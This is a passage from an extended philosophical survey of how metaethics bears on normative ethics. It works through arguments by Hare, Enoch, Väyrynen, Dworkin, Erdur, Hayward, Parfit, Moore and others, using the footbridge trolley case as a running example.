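Hare's argument is more ambitious because his account of moral language does not mention happiness or preferences. He held that judgments about what someone ought to do have two logical features. They are prescriptive, so a person who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is prescribing that she do it. They are also universalisable, so she must make the same judgment about every exactly similar case, whichever position she occupies in it. This view is called universal prescriptivism. In *Moral Thinking*, Hare tried to derive preference utilitarianism from it. On that theory, the right act is the one that best satisfies the preferences of everyone affected, giving more weight to stronger preferences. Applied to the footbridge, his argument goes roughly as follows:

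1. If the bystander judges that he ought to push the man, he prescribes pushing in every exactly similar case, including cases in which he is the man or one of the workmen.
2. To make this judgment rationally, he must know what it would be like to be each of them, including how strongly each wants to live.
3. If he fully knows this, he acquires equally strong preferences about what should happen to him if he were in their positions.
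4. He should settle conflicts between these preferences as he would settle any conflict between his own preferences, by letting the greater total strength win.
5. So he will prescribe whatever best satisfies the preferences of everyone affected.

Suppose each of the six people in danger has a preference to live of strength 10, and the bystander's horror of pushing has strength 5. The preferences in favour of pushing add up to 50 and those against to 15, so he will prescribe pushing.

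Hare would not have wanted most people to reason this way in the footbridge case. He distinguished critical thinking, which requires time and full information, from the intuitive principles of everyday life. People in an emergency know little and deceive themselves easily, so someone thinking critically would probably recommend raising people with a deep aversion to killing. Hare could therefore agree with the deontologist that a decent bystander would refuse to push, but his reason for wanting bystanders to be like that would be utilitarian.

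An amoralist can avoid the first step by making no judgments about what anyone ought to do, and Hare accepted that this was consistent. Others can reject prescriptivism because depressed people seem to make moral judgments without being motivated by them. Universalisability is harder to reject, but it doesn't favour utilitarianism, since "Nobody may push anyone off a bridge" is as universal as "Everyone must maximise happiness."

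Critics of the second step can say that a person who judges without imagining how others feel is callous but not necessarily irrational. Hare answered that anyone who prescribes something for a situation should know what she is prescribing, and that the feelings of the people in it are part of the situation.

The third step concerns taking on other people's preferences. Hare thought that regarding a person in an imagined situation as *oneself* already involves caring about satisfying that person's preferences. But a woman who knows that she would crave heroin if she became an addict may now want her friends to refuse her the drug in that event. She may fully understand the craving without wanting to satisfy it. Hare could reply that addicts often also want to be free of the drug, so satisfying their preferences overall would mean refusing it. That may be true, but the woman can prefer that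 her friends refuse without first working this out.

The most famous difficulty, the problem of the fanatic, concerns the fourth step. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare imagined a Nazi who wants all Jews killed and sincerely prescribes that he be killed too if he turns out to be Jewish. The Nazi makes no logical mistake, and Hare conceded at the time that his argument could not move such a person, though he thought there were very few of them. In *Moral Thinking* he argued that a fully informed Nazi would acquire his victims' preferences, and that only a desire of fantastic strength could outweigh them all. If a Nazi had such a desire, preference utilitarianism would recommend satisfying it. Many people will find this unacceptable, because they think a persecutor's hatred should not count in favour of persecution, however strong it is.

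Like the fanatic, the deontologist on the footbridge holds to her conviction against her own interests. She thinks nobody may push the man, even if she is one of the five workmen. Hare would treat her conviction as one more preference, to be weighed by its strength. She will reply that it is a judgment about which preferences the bystander may act on, not another preference to be weighed. Hare needs a reason to treat convictions and desires alike, and someone who doesn't already accept prescriptivism is unlikely to find one in the logic of "ought". Even someone who accepts that moral judgments are prescriptions could deny that she must add up everyone's preferences before making one. Väyrynen reports widespread suspicion of arguments of this sort, including Hare's.

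### Enoch on standing one's ground

David Enoch also connects metaethics with normative ethics, but he uses a moral principle to argue against a group of metaethical theories. Suppose that two friends want to spend the afternoon together. One wants to play tennis and the other wants to see a film. They should compromise, perhaps by tossing a coin, and it would be wrong for either to insist on getting her way. Now suppose that they disagree about the way to a house, and one of them is right and has better evidence. She may stand her ground. Enoch thinks that moral conflicts are more like the dispute about the route. His argument, which Manne and Sobel, in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*, discuss in detail, goes roughly as follows:

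1. If two people are in conflict only because their preferences differ, they should settle it impartially, and neither may stand her ground.
2. If subjectivism is true, people in a moral conflict are in conflict only because their preferences differ.
3. So if subjectivism is true, neither side in a moral conflict may stand her ground.
4. But people often may stand their ground in moral conflicts, for example when someone proposes a joint activity that would cause dogs serious pain.
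5. So subjectivism is false.

Enoch calls the principle in the first step Impartiality. He first targets a crude subjectivism on which moral preferences are no different from a preference for tennis, but he thinks the argument also counts against expressivism and other views that base morality on our responses. In the 3:16 AM interview *shameless realism goes robust*, he says the difference between the two kinds of conflict is close to what many people mean by "objectivity".

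Manne and Sobel doubt that Impartiality is true of preferences in general. If you have two watches and I want both, you don't owe me one of them. If I would like there to be more stars in the sky and you like it as it is, I am under no pressure to become indifferent. Enoch accepts that Impartiality has exceptions. Manne and Sobel suspect that compromise is appropriate in the tennis case because both friends want to spend the afternoon together. The need to act together can also arise in a moral conflict. If two rescuers can save a child only if they agree on a method, and each thinks a different method slightly better morally, they should toss a coin.

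A subjectivist could object to the second step by saying that moral preferences are special. Enoch thinks this would be ad hoc without some independent reason to believe it. Manne and Sobel reply that the subjectivist might instead appeal to a general principle, that people may stand their ground in any kind of conflict when it is particularly important that they get their way. They imagine a married couple, Jack and Jill, who share vegetarian meals. Jack wants to start eating shrimp, and Jill wants just as strongly not to. In one version she finds shrimp disgusting, and in another she thinks that eating them is wrong. Manne and Sobel think that she may refuse in both versions, because it is important for people to be able to veto what they eat.

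They also describe a moral conflict in which standing one's ground seems unreasonable, and this limits the fourth step. Two friends plan to volunteer together. One thinks it morally better to help a local film society, the other to help teach tennis to troubled young people. Neither would be justified in refusing to compromise, just as if they were choosing between a film and a game of tennis for fun.

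But crude subjectivists cannot easily use the principle about importance. They can't explain why we may refuse to join in torturing a dog just by saying that the refusal is important *to us*, since the torture may be important to the other person. Manne and Sobel concede that a view with no other notion of importance may be in trouble. Expressivists can say that preventing the dog's pain is important regardless of what anyone prefers, and treat this as another moral claim that expresses an attitude. Enoch's argument is therefore strongest against a view that few philosophers hold.

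### Morally relevant without being moral

In *How Objectivity Matters*, Enoch describes his argument as "partly normative" because Impartiality is a moral principle, so subjectivism alone does not imply that anyone should compromise about torturing dogs. In *Expressivism and moral independence*, Salinger (2023) explains why this matters by asking separately whether the expressivist claim that moral judgments are desire-like attitudes is a moral claim and whether it is morally relevant.

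He answers the first question by asking what moral claims are about. Following Gibbard, he supposes that for an expressivist, moral claims answer questions such as what to blame people for, and that the answers are plans. A factual claim rules out a plan only by making it impossible to carry out. If a building has fourteen floors, nobody can carry out a plan to walk to its twentieth. But if moral judgments are attitudes, we can still either blame people for stealing or not blame them. Apart from a few odd cases, such as a plan to blame someone for accepting a false theory of moral judgment, the claim that moral judgments are attitudes rules out no plan for blaming, so it is not a moral claim, at least by the expressivist's own standards.

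An opponent might say, "Stealing is wrong, but nothing would be wrong if expressivism were true." Salinger reads this as a plan to blame people for stealing if expressivism is false and to blame nobody for anything if it is true. Expressivism does not make this plan impossible to carry out either. A cognitivist may reject Salinger's starting point because she thinks moral claims are descriptions, not plans. But he is working out what expressivists are entitled to say.

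A claim can be morally relevant without being a moral claim. For example, many people would blame investors in fossil fuels only because burning these fuels damages the climate, which is a claim of climate science, not ethics. Similarly, someone may think that it is permissible to use force to prevent harm only if the harm is objectively wrong, as Jeremy Fantl argued in 2006. She can reason from her moral views to the conclusion that subjectivism is false. Salinger takes no position on whether such arguments succeed, but he points out that they are moral arguments. A subjectivist can answer them by defending a different view of when people may use force or refuse to compromise.

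The independence thesis therefore needs a qualification. A more interesting version is that no metaethical position has moral consequences without a moral premise. Otherwise, even the claim that arsenic is poisonous would violate the thesis, since together with a principle against poisoning people it implies that we should not put arsenic in their food.

### Väyrynen's recipe

Väyrynen offers what he calls a general recipe for finding violations of independence. It relies on the idea of making a normative difference. Roughly, a factor does this if things would have differed in being right, good or wrong without it. His argument goes as follows:

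1. Some metaethical claims pick out factors that make a normative difference.
2. A factor makes a normative difference only if it is normatively relevant.
3. The claim that a factor is normatively relevant is itself a normative claim.
4. So some metaethical claims commit the people who accept them to normative claims.

He applies this to three subjects: whether basic moral principles could have been different, whether moral words are vague, and how moral words get their reference. The last concerns the Cornell realists' theory that "right" refers to whatever property causally regulates our use of the word. Suppose the properties of maximising utility and passing Kant's test fit our use of "right" equally well. Kant's test roughly asks whether a person could will that everyone act on her principle. If maximising utility regulates our use, "right" refers to maximising utility, and "Pushing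 the man is right" is true, other things being equal. If Kant's test had regulated it instead, "right" would have applied to different acts, presumably not including this one.

The causal history of the word therefore affects which acts count as right. The second step implies that this history is normatively relevant, and the third implies that calling it relevant is a normative claim. A Cornell realist who accepts the causal theory is committed to that claim, though it would not settle what the bystander should do. Väyrynen adds that if causal regulation were irrelevant, it would be hard to see why we should care whether our acts maximise utility rather than whether they pass Kant's test.

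The main objection to the first step is that it confuses a word with what the word refers to. If people had used the word "tiger" for lions, it would have applied to animals with manes, but tigers would still have had stripes. Similarly, a different causal history might have given the word "right" a different reference without changing whether pushing the man is right.

Väyrynen replies that "right" is unlike "tiger" because people use it to settle what to do. Someone who discovers that the standards governing the English word "right" are defective might accept that "Pushing is right" is true by those standards and still refuse to conclude that pushing is the thing to do. He infers that when we move from the truth of the sentence to a decision, we presuppose that the standards are not arbitrary. He admits that he has not fully defended this reply. A causal theorist could agree that people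 presuppose this when deciding what to do, but deny that this presupposition is part of a theory of reference.

The second step is easier to accept because Väyrynen allows a factor to be relevant derivatively. If I have promised to give you an apple, it matters whether the fruit in my hand is an apple, but only because of the promise. Allowing derivative relevance also weakens the conclusion, since the causal history of a word might matter only derivatively.

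A critic of the third step might say that a claim about what makes acts right is metaphysical rather than normative. Väyrynen thinks it can be both. Two normative theories may agree about which acts are permissible and differ only about what makes them permissible. If claims about what makes acts right were not normative, it would be hard to explain why these are rival normative theories.

Some philosophers would use the same considerations to reject the causal theory. A word's causal history seems to have no bearing on how anyone should act, so if an act's rightness depended on that history, they say, rightness would have no bearing on it either. Väyrynen replies that Boyd's version of the theory adds a condition that "good" refers to goodness only if using the word helps people learn more about what is good. So nobody could find out which property regulates the word without asking which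 things are good. This protects the theory from the objection, but it also means we already need some moral knowledge to apply it.

### Learning ethics from a theory of reference

Even if a theory of reference has moral implications, it may not help anyone discover them. In *Against Metasemantics-First Moral Epistemology*, Hambly and Yeo consider an argument like the one from analytic utilitarianism, except that it starts from Boyd's theory. If "right" refers to whatever property causally regulates its use, and maximising happiness is that property, then an act is right if and only if it maximises happiness. Hambly and Yeo do not challenge the argument's logic, but they argue that it fails to transmit justification, meaning that reasons to accept the premises give no new reason to accept the conclusion.

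They compare it to an argument about a zoo. The animals in a pen look like zebras, so they are zebras, so they are not mules painted to look like zebras. The conclusion follows, but painted mules would look the same, so the animals' appearance is no evidence against them. We can treat the appearance as evidence of zebras only if we already have reason to think that nobody has painted any mules.

Hambly and Yeo think that Boyd's theory depends on background assumptions in a similar way. Philosophers judge a theory of reference partly by its results, and would reject one on which "Madagascar" referred to the wrong place. They would likewise reject a theory of "right" on which giving to charity was not right. But then they have assumed that giving to charity is right, so they cannot use the theory to justify that judgment.

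The argument may also not need to go through a theory of reference. If Jones kicks a ball between two white posts, this is evidence that he has scored, and so that a game of football is taking place. But the kick would be equally good evidence of a game if the referee had disallowed the goal. Similarly, our judgments about particular acts support a general principle about rightness directly, whether or not they also support Boyd's theory.

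Their remaining objection is that people are not disposed to accept that a property matters morally until they have checked, for example by considering cases or thinking about the property itself. A good theory of moral language should take account of this disposition, so the work that supports Boyd's theory also gives us a reason not to rely on the argument. It is like proving a theorem and then learning that your coffee contained a drug that causes mistakes in reasoning.

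These objections do not apply equally to every theory. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit hold that "right" refers to the property that plays a certain role in ordinary moral thinking. Hambly and Yeo think that all three objections apply if this means moral thinking as it is now. If it means the moral thinking people would reach after debate and reflection, a theorist may have to make the missing check and justify her assumptions. But the detour remains, because the judgments people reached would support the principle anyway.

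A defender of such arguments could say that we might use confident judgments about charity and cruelty to find the best theory of reference, and then use that theory to settle hard cases such as the footbridge case. Hambly and Yeo doubt this, because the theorist has only assumed that the confident judgments are true. A theorist with independent reasons for those judgments can avoid this objection, but she must still show that the theory gives her more than ordinary generalisation from them would.

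Laura and François Schroeter raise a different difficulty. They argue that we cannot tell whether a way of forming moral judgments is reliable until we know what the judgments are about, just as we cannot tell whether a darts player has a good technique until we know which target she is aiming at. Hambly and Yeo reply that if two targets overlap and most of her darts land in the overlap, her technique is reliable whichever target she was aiming at. Theories of reference similarly give the same answers in easy cases, such as helping someone without sacrificing anything, so we can test our methods on those.

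Väyrynen's conclusion can still hold, because he claims that some theories of reference commit people to moral claims, not that they are a good way to discover moral truths. Someone who rejects those moral claims can also treat them as evidence against the theory, as the deontologist could if the causal theory implied that the bystander ought to push.

### McPherson on method

McPherson argues that normative ethicists need metaethics even if no metaethical theory implies any particular moral claim. Normative ethicists disagree about method, including how far to trust judgments about imaginary cases, and metaethical theories often imply something about how people could learn moral truths. He also thinks metaethics is at least roughly as well supported as normative ethics. If so, ethicists who want to find the correct normative theory would do best to work on both together.

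Metaethical theories can differ on how much weight to give the common judgment that pushing is wrong in the footbridge case. Russ Shafer-Landau, a non-naturalist, thinks people can know some basic moral principles by reflection alone, so he can give considered judgments a central role. On Boyd's theory, our intuitions about the push are more like early speakers' ideas about what water is made of, and the right method resembles that of the human sciences. Gibbard thinks expressivists have some reason to trust their existing moral judgments, but also a reason to distrust attitudes that make life go badly for the people who hold them and those they care about. He concludes that these considerations support a utilitarian approach, though they do not entail it.

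Metaethics may matter even to normative ethicists who use John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which they adjust judgments and principles until they fit together. Rawls hoped this method would allow normative ethics to proceed without metaethics. But his later version requires people to consider all reasonable arguments for and against each moral theory, and McPherson points out that some of those arguments may have metaethical premises.

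McPherson's claim that metaethics is about as well supported as normative ethics is more controversial. It is obvious that torturing a child for fun is wrong, and hard to think of anything as obvious in metaethics. McPherson answers that this compares a particular moral judgment with a metaethical theory, and that theories are controversial in both fields. He adds that metaethicists have to fit their views to what we know about language and the mind, and that their emotions and interests are less likely to mislead them. The last point is open to doubt, since someone with a guilty conscience might find it comforting to believe that nothing is wrong. But McPherson needs only the claim that metaethics is not much less well supported than normative ethics.

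Hambly and Yeo's argument suggests a limit on how far metaethics can change the method of ethics. If part of the support for Boyd's theory comes from its agreement with our moral judgments, using the theory to dismiss those judgments wholesale would weaken the case for it. This is compatible with McPherson's proposal, since he does not think ethicists should settle metaethics first.

How finely one classifies metaethical theories also matters. Boyd, Jackson and Pettit are all naturalist realists, but Jackson and Pettit's theory gives common moral opinions a role in fixing what moral words mean, so it supports a method that relies much more on intuition than Boyd's does. McPherson traces the difference to their theories of how words get their reference. Someone who knew only that a philosopher was a naturalist realist could not tell whether that philosopher ought to trust her intuition about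 the man on the bridge.

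## Whether metaethical claims are themselves moral claims

Väyrynen argues that some metaethical claims commit people to moral ones. Dworkin's *Objectivity and Truth* (1996) had already made the bolder suggestion that metaethical claims are themselves moral claims if they say anything sensible. Suppose an onlooker tells the deontologist that pushing the man off the footbridge is wrong, but not *objectively* wrong. The onlooker thinks he is commenting on the dispute from outside it, but in Dworkin's view he has either taken a side or said nothing sensible.

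### Dworkin's challenge

Dworkin calls philosophers archimedean if they claim to judge the whole of morality from a point outside it. The name refers to Archimedes, who supposedly said he could move the earth if he had one fixed point to stand on. An archimedean sceptic usually claims to rely on no moral premises and to leave everyone's moral opinions unchanged. For example, she agrees that slavery is wrong and denies only that it is objectively wrong.

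Many familiar sceptics rely on moral premises. Someone who thinks that nothing is wrong because there is no God, for example, assumes that only God's will could make an act wrong. To be consistent, he also has to stop condemning people.

Dworkin's argument against the sceptic who claims to be neutral goes roughly as follows:

1. A sceptic who takes no moral side must accept "Slavery is wrong" and deny some further claim, such as "Slavery is objectively wrong".
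2. If the further claim only repeats or elaborates a moral claim, then anyone who denies it takes a moral side.
3. So the sceptic needs a reading of the further claim that is not moral, and that people who make the claim could plausibly have in mind.
4. There is no such reading.
5. So the sceptic has nothing to deny unless she takes a moral side.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth step, which Dworkin defends by testing one reading after another. He starts with the ordinary meaning of "objectively." A man who calls football worthless may admit that this is only his taste and that other people have no reason to share it. If he calls slavery objectively wrong, he means that this opinion is more than his taste and that other people do have reason to share it.

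| What "Slavery is objectively wrong" might mean | What someone who denies it says | Dworkin's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Slavery really is wrong | Slavery is not wrong | A moral claim, made with emphasis |
| Slavery would be wrong even if everyone approved of it | Slavery would not be wrong if everyone approved of it | A further moral claim |
| Wrongness acts directly on our minds, as light acts on film | Wrongness has no such power | Absurd, and not what anyone means |
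| Anyone who disagrees lacks information or cannot think properly | Someone could disagree without any such defect | Empty rhetoric, unless there is evidence of a defect |

The last reading comes from Crispin Wright. If two fax machines receive the same page and print different things, at least one is faulty. Wright thinks that if people can likewise represent moral facts that are independent of them, a moral disagreement must also come from some defect or missing information. Dworkin replies that people have good reason to look for such an explanation, but no reason to insist that there must be one.

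Dworkin treats realists the same way. He thinks a philosopher who says that rightness is the same property as maximising happiness believes nothing more than one who says that only maximising happiness can make an act right. Comparing Sidgwick and Moore gives reason to doubt this, since Moore's metaethical claim seemed to explain something that Sidgwick's theory did not.

Dworkin admits that he cannot imagine every possible reading, so the strength of the fourth step depends on how complete his list is. One of his examples is also less convincing than it looks. Three people argue about abortion after a diagnosis of serious fetal abnormality. One thinks it forbidden, another mandatory, and another permissible. A fourth says that they are all mistaken, because there are no moral properties. Dworkin thinks her view has the same practical implications as the view that abortion is permissible.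 But the person who thinks it permissible also thinks it would be wrong to interfere with the decision on moral grounds, and the fourth person cannot say that anything would be wrong.

Dworkin reads Mackie as a sceptic who does not claim to be neutral. He replies that it is clearly easier to believe that people have a fallible capacity for moral judgment, separate from their other abilities, than to believe that there is no moral objection to torturing a child for fun. An error theorist can reply that these are not the only options, because she does not say that torture is permissible.

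### Blackburn and Kramer

Other philosophers share Dworkin's view that questions about objectivity belong to morality. Blanchard (2019) names Matthew Kramer as one. As its title suggests, Kramer's *Moral Realism as a Moral Doctrine* (2009) defends realism as a moral position, not as a neutral theory about morality.

In a reply to Dworkin, Blackburn (1996) noted that he himself had been making the same point since 1980. He calls it metaethical minimalism, and it allows quasi-realists to accept that slavery would be wrong whatever anyone thought.

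Dworkin and Blackburn disagree about whether this leaves philosophers anything to do. Dworkin thinks that if Blackburn accepts all the realist's claims, he has nothing left to deny, and his theory vanishes. Blackburn answers that his project is to explain moral judgment, not to oppose anyone. Moral judgments move people to act, as desires do, but people also argue about them and call them true, as they do with beliefs. Trying to explain how one state of mind does both doesn't require condemning or excusing anything. Blackburn adds that Dworkin is inconsistent when he accuses expressivists of asking people to revise what they think. If what people think consists only of moral claims, expressivists ask for no revision, because they condemn genocide too.

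Blackburn seems to be right that there is a question here, and Dworkin answers part of it himself. Dworkin suggests that we would not normally say that someone really believes cheating is wrong if she feels no reluctance to cheat. He explains this by the way we ascribe beliefs, desires and meanings together to make sense of what people do. This is a substantive claim about moral judgment, but someone can accept it without taking a view about whether cheating is wrong.

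### A subject of its own?

Dworkin holds that metaethical claims are really moral claims, and that nobody can take a position outside morality. Bloomfield, in *Archimedeanism and Why Metaethics Matters*, argues that Dworkin cannot state this view without taking such a position himself. The view is a claim about metaethics. If it is a moral claim, it is hard to see what it requires anyone to do. If it isn't, then at least one claim about morality comes from outside morality. Dworkin could say that it is a claim about what certain sentences mean, of the kind a linguist might make. But then he has no obvious reason to exclude other claims about the meaning of moral sentences, including the expressivist's.

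Bloomfield also argues that the same sentence can be a moral claim in one conversation and not in another. His example is "There is no right answer to the question whether slavery is wicked". A bigot might say this because he thinks the arguments for and against slavery are evenly balanced, which is a repugnant moral opinion. A relativist might say it to a realist while discussing whether moral questions have right answers, with slavery only as an example. So it is not enough for Dworkin to show that people could use a sentence to make a moral claim. But Dworkin can ask the relativist whether slaveholders acted wrongly in a society that approved of slavery. If her theory obliges her to say that they did not, she has taken a side on a moral question, even if she did not mean to discuss one.

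Under the test Bloomfield proposes, a metaethical claim is neutral about a moral question if people who accept it and people who reject it can each consistently give either answer. "There are no mind-independent moral properties" is neutral in this sense about whether abortion is immoral. But so is "Stealing is wrong," which is plainly a moral claim, so neutrality about one moral question doesn't show that a claim is outside morality. A claim from outside morality ought to be neutral about every moral question, and the claim about mind-independence may not be neutral about whether slavery would be wrong if everyone approved of it.

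### Disputes about how to argue

Bloomfield thinks metaethics is neutral but still matters because it affects the ground rules of moral argument, such as what counts as evidence. Orsi's *Meta-ethical Disagreements* (2020) uses a similar idea to defend metaethics in a different way, while accepting much more of Dworkin's argument.

Orsi first defends Dworkin against an example from McPherson. Two theists accept utilitarianism and think that God necessarily approves of all right acts and no others. One thinks that God's approval makes these acts right, and the other denies it. McPherson counts this as a metaethical disagreement between people who share a normative theory. Orsi replies that a dispute about what makes acts right is a moral dispute. He adds that their views may call for different attitudes toward God, since a being who is the source of right and wrong might deserve more obedience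 than one who always recognises them.

But Orsi notices that Dworkin does not call the last two readings in the table moral claims in disguise. He objects instead that nobody would defend a moral opinion by citing the effect of wrongness on her brain, and that nobody should accuse all her opponents of a defect without evidence. These objections are about how to conduct a moral argument, and Orsi thinks that many metaethical disputes are too. If naturalism is true, it may be appropriate to settle moral disagreements by empirical methods. If moral judgments necessarily motivate people, anyone who tries to change another person's moral opinion is also trying to change what that person wants. Enoch's argument about when people may stand their ground is another example.

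These are normative questions, but Orsi thinks they need not be moral ones, since an argument may be bad only because it is irrelevant or ineffective. Even if they are moral questions, answering them does not settle whether to push the man off the bridge.

The difficulty is that two theories might recommend the same conduct in every argument and still differ. Streumer imagines two communities that argue about lying in exactly the same way but mean different things by "wrong". If there is a real question about which community we resemble, it isn't a question about how to argue. Orsi accepts that questions about meaning and psychology remain relevant, and leaves open whether quasi-realism has any special implications for moral argument.

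### Quietism

Dworkin calls himself a realist because he thinks that moral opinions can be objectively true and that many are, but he refuses to defend this view from outside morality. Philosophers call this combination quietism, and *Why realists must reject normative quietism* (Wodak 2016) lists Thomas Nagel, Parfit and Scanlon as its other leading defenders. Scanlon's version covers reasons in general. It divides thought into domains, each with its own standards for settling what exists, such as proof in mathematics. Scanlon thinks that if we have good moral grounds for saying there is a reason not to push the man, there is no further question about whether such reasons are part of the universe.

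In *Against Quietist Normative Realism* (2010), McPherson replies that Scanlon has only moved the metaphysical question. Both McPherson and Enoch have made the point by imagining a rival standard for guiding action, on which there is a "schmeason" to do whatever causes pain. Claims about schmeasons are as correct by the standards of their own domain as claims about reasons are by the standards of theirs. A realist wants to say that people who follow schmeasons are making a mistake, not just following a different standard, but it is unclear how a quietist can explain this.

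The quietist can answer that "Which standard should we follow?" is itself a normative question, and that we should follow reasons, because pain is bad. People who follow schmeasons could give a matching answer in their own vocabulary. Quietists think this symmetry is harmless, because nobody can justify a standard without using one. Their critics think it leaves quietists without the objectivity that made realism attractive.

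In *What do you mean "This isn't the question"?*, a later paper on Scanlon, Enoch and McPherson (2016) ask what a domain is and what it takes for something to exist in one. They also doubt that his view explains much or is clearly distinct from its rivals. Wodak argues that if quietism is true, we can create reasons from nothing. This would be a serious problem for realist quietists, since realists do not think reasons are ours to create.

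### Does realism give the wrong reason?

If metaethical positions are moral claims, or include some, then people can object to them on moral grounds. Erdur does this in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Realism* by repeatedly asking "why?" Suppose a woman kills an attacker and does nothing wrong. Her act was not wrong because it was self-defence, and a Kantian might say that self-defence matters because everyone could will to act on the principle of defending their own life. When someone asks why that matters, Erdur thinks a realist has to say that an independent reality dictates it. She concludes that realism is a very general moral claim about why right acts are right and wrong acts are wrong.

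Erdur rejects the claim that genocide is ultimately wrong because of an independent moral reality. She thinks it is wrong because of the suffering and loss it involves, and that it would be wrong even if there were no such reality. Realists will object that moral truths are necessary, so it makes no sense to ask what would follow if that reality were absent. Erdur answers that we can ask whether something is morally relevant even if it could not have been otherwise. If someone said that genocide is wrong because 2 plus 2 equals 4, we would reject this explanation, though arithmetic could not have been different. She also rejects the view that genocide is ultimately wrong because we judge it to be, and recommends that we stop giving reasons when any further reason would weaken the case.

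Blanchard (2019), in *Melis Erdur's Moral Argument Against Moral Realism*, replies that Erdur uses "why" in two senses. If Newton cites the law of inertia to explain why an object stays at rest, and someone asks why that law makes a difference, the answer "Because an independent reality dictates it" adds nothing to the physics. It might still be a sensible answer to a philosopher who asks whether the law is real or only a useful construction. Similarly, a realist can say that genocide is wrong because of the suffering it involves, and that this fact is independent of what anyone thinks, without offering the independence as a competing reason why genocide is wrong.

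If realists offered independence as the ultimate reason why genocide is wrong, they would be making a false moral claim, and Erdur's objection would bear on the truth of realism. Blanchard's reply seems to show that they need not offer that reason. The objection is stronger against a divine command theorist, who does say that God's commands make acts wrong. Some realists also claim that people may stand their ground in moral disputes only if realism is true. Blanchard thinks that if this claim is objectionable, they should give it up, and that they can still keep realism.

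### Hayward on conditional commitments

Hayward (2019), in *Immoral realism*, directs a related objection at non-naturalists. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Non-naturalists think that things matter only if there are non-natural moral facts.
2. These facts cause nothing, so a man could be right about everything in his partner's life and feelings but wrong about whether there are any such facts.
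3. So a non-naturalist must accept that if there are no such facts, his partner's pain does not matter.
4. It is wrong to make one's commitment to a partner conditional on this.
5. So non-naturalists believe something that it is wrong to believe.

Hayward compares them to a baseball fan who sincerely thinks nothing matters if the Mets lose tonight, and to a man who will care for his partner only while her body mass index stays within a certain range.

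Non-naturalists usually think the basic moral facts hold necessarily, so they can say the condition will never fail. Hayward replies that we judge people even by their attitudes to impossible cases. Someone willing to torture Doctor Who, a fictional character who can change the past, reveals something bad about himself. A non-naturalist might also lose confidence in her theory, as other philosophers have, and she needs a view about what she should do then.

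Hayward concedes that his argument doesn't show that there are no non-natural facts. It can be wrong to believe something that is true. For example, a woman may betray a loyal friend by suspecting him of theft on no evidence, even if he turns out to be the thief. But the argument does bear on the first step, the claim that only non-natural facts could make Hayward's partner matter. If she would matter whether or not there were such facts, that claim is false.

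A non-naturalist could therefore drop that claim and still believe in non-natural facts. If chemists turned out to be wrong about hydrogen, someone who believes that water is H2O would conclude that water was something else, not that there was no water in her glass. Similarly, a non-naturalist might say that if her theory turned out to be wrong, she would accept a different account of why her partner matters. Hayward answers that if another account would do, there is much less reason to believe in non-natural facts. This is a good reply to someone who believes in them because she thinks nothing else could have moral authority, but not to someone who believes in them because of Moore's open-question argument.

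### Parfit's wasted life

Parfit is the clearest example of a philosopher who thought that only irreducible normative truths would do. In *On What Matters*, he wrote that if there were no such truths, he, Sidgwick and Ross "would have wasted much of our lives". Schroeder, in *What Matters about Meta-ethics?*, points out that this is no evidence that such truths exist, since brilliant people can waste their lives. It may even be a reason to trust Parfit's intuitions about the question less, because he had so much at stake.

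Schroeder also argues that Parfit was wrong about the stakes. His argument, slightly shortened, is:

1. Parfit's earlier book, *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is one of the last century's most important contributions to progress in normative ethics.
2. Progress in normative ethics is one of the things that matter most.
3. Nobody who makes such a contribution to one of the things that matter most has wasted his life.
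4. So Parfit has not wasted his life.

Some metaethical theories do threaten these premises. If Ayer's emotivism is true, it is hard to see what progress in normative ethics would be, and if nothing matters, progress doesn't matter either. Schroeder thinks truths about what matters reduce to truths we can state without normative words, but he accepts all of the premises. He calls his view conservative because he is more confident that some things matter than that any such reduction succeeds, and would give up the reduction if the two conflicted. A "flamboyant" reductionist would sooner give up the claim that some things matter. Schroeder thinks Parfit had reason to hope that the flamboyant view was false, but no reason to hope the same of the conservative view.

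Parfit thought the conservative view was impossible because he believed that a reducible truth could not be a truth about what matters. His argument for this, the triviality objection, does bear on whether reductionism is true. When we say "Acts that maximise happiness are right", we seem to say that these acts have a further property, rightness. Parfit argued that if being right were the same property as maximising happiness, we would be saying only that acts that maximise happiness maximise happiness.

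Schroeder replies that the argument assumes what it is supposed to prove, since only someone who already rejects the reduction will insist that rightness is a further property. He adds that a normative claim can be informative in other ways. For example, someone who says there is a reason to apologise usually suggests that the reason is fairly weighty. This is a further normative matter, even if what it is to be a reason can be explained without normative words.

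## What two people disagree about when their moral theories conflict

Suppose the reductionists whom Parfit opposed are correct, and that being right is the same property as maximising happiness. The deontologist on the footbridge can agree that pushing the man would maximise happiness and still deny that it would be right. She may be making a mistake, like someone who denies that the water in her glass is H2O. Or she may be using "right" for something else, in which case she and the consequentialist are not contradicting each other. Anyone who explains what moral sentences mean or express must choose between answers like these.

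The table assumes that the two people on the bridge agree about everything that will happen if the man falls.

| Position | What they disagree about | Could both be right? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Subjectivism | Nothing, though their attitudes differ | Yes |
| Early non-cognitivism | At most, what to approve of | Neither says anything true or false |
| Quasi-realism | Whether pushing is wrong, which involves a clash of attitudes | No, as both will say |
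| Error theory | Whether the push has a property that nothing has | No, both are mistaken |
| Cornell realism | Whether the push has the natural property that regulates the word "wrong" | Only if different properties regulate their words |
| Non-naturalism | Whether the push has a property that no science studies | No |
| Kantian constructivism | What rational agents could consistently will | No |

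Most people would say that the two of them disagree and that they can't both be right. Simple Subjectivism conflicts with this directly, and Cornell realism conflicts with it in some circumstances.

### Two reports of feeling

In *The Objectivity of Moral Judgements*, a chapter of his *Ethics* (1912), Moore examined the view that anyone who calls an action right merely asserts that he has a certain feeling towards it. He argued that, on this view, the same action can be both right and wrong. If the consequentialist who calls pushing the man right means only that he approves of it, his claim is true as long as he approves, so pushing is right. The deontologist disapproves, so by the same reasoning pushing is wrong.

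Moore considered whether people's feelings differ as much as their moral opinions do, since a man may sincerely call an action right and still feel some disapproval of it. But he thought it hardly possible to doubt that some societies have approved of actions that others strongly condemn. One person's feelings can also change, and if rightness depended on those feelings, the very same act that used to be wrong would now be right.

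A subjectivist can resist this argument. If the consequentialist says "I am hungry" and speaks truly, it doesn't follow that the deontologist is hungry. Likewise, the deontologist can admit that the consequentialist speaks truly when he says "Pushing is right" without saying herself that pushing is right.

This reply is open to Moore's other objection. If both people are only reporting their feelings, both reports can be true, so they do not conflict. Someone who says he likes sugar does not contradict someone who says she doesn't.

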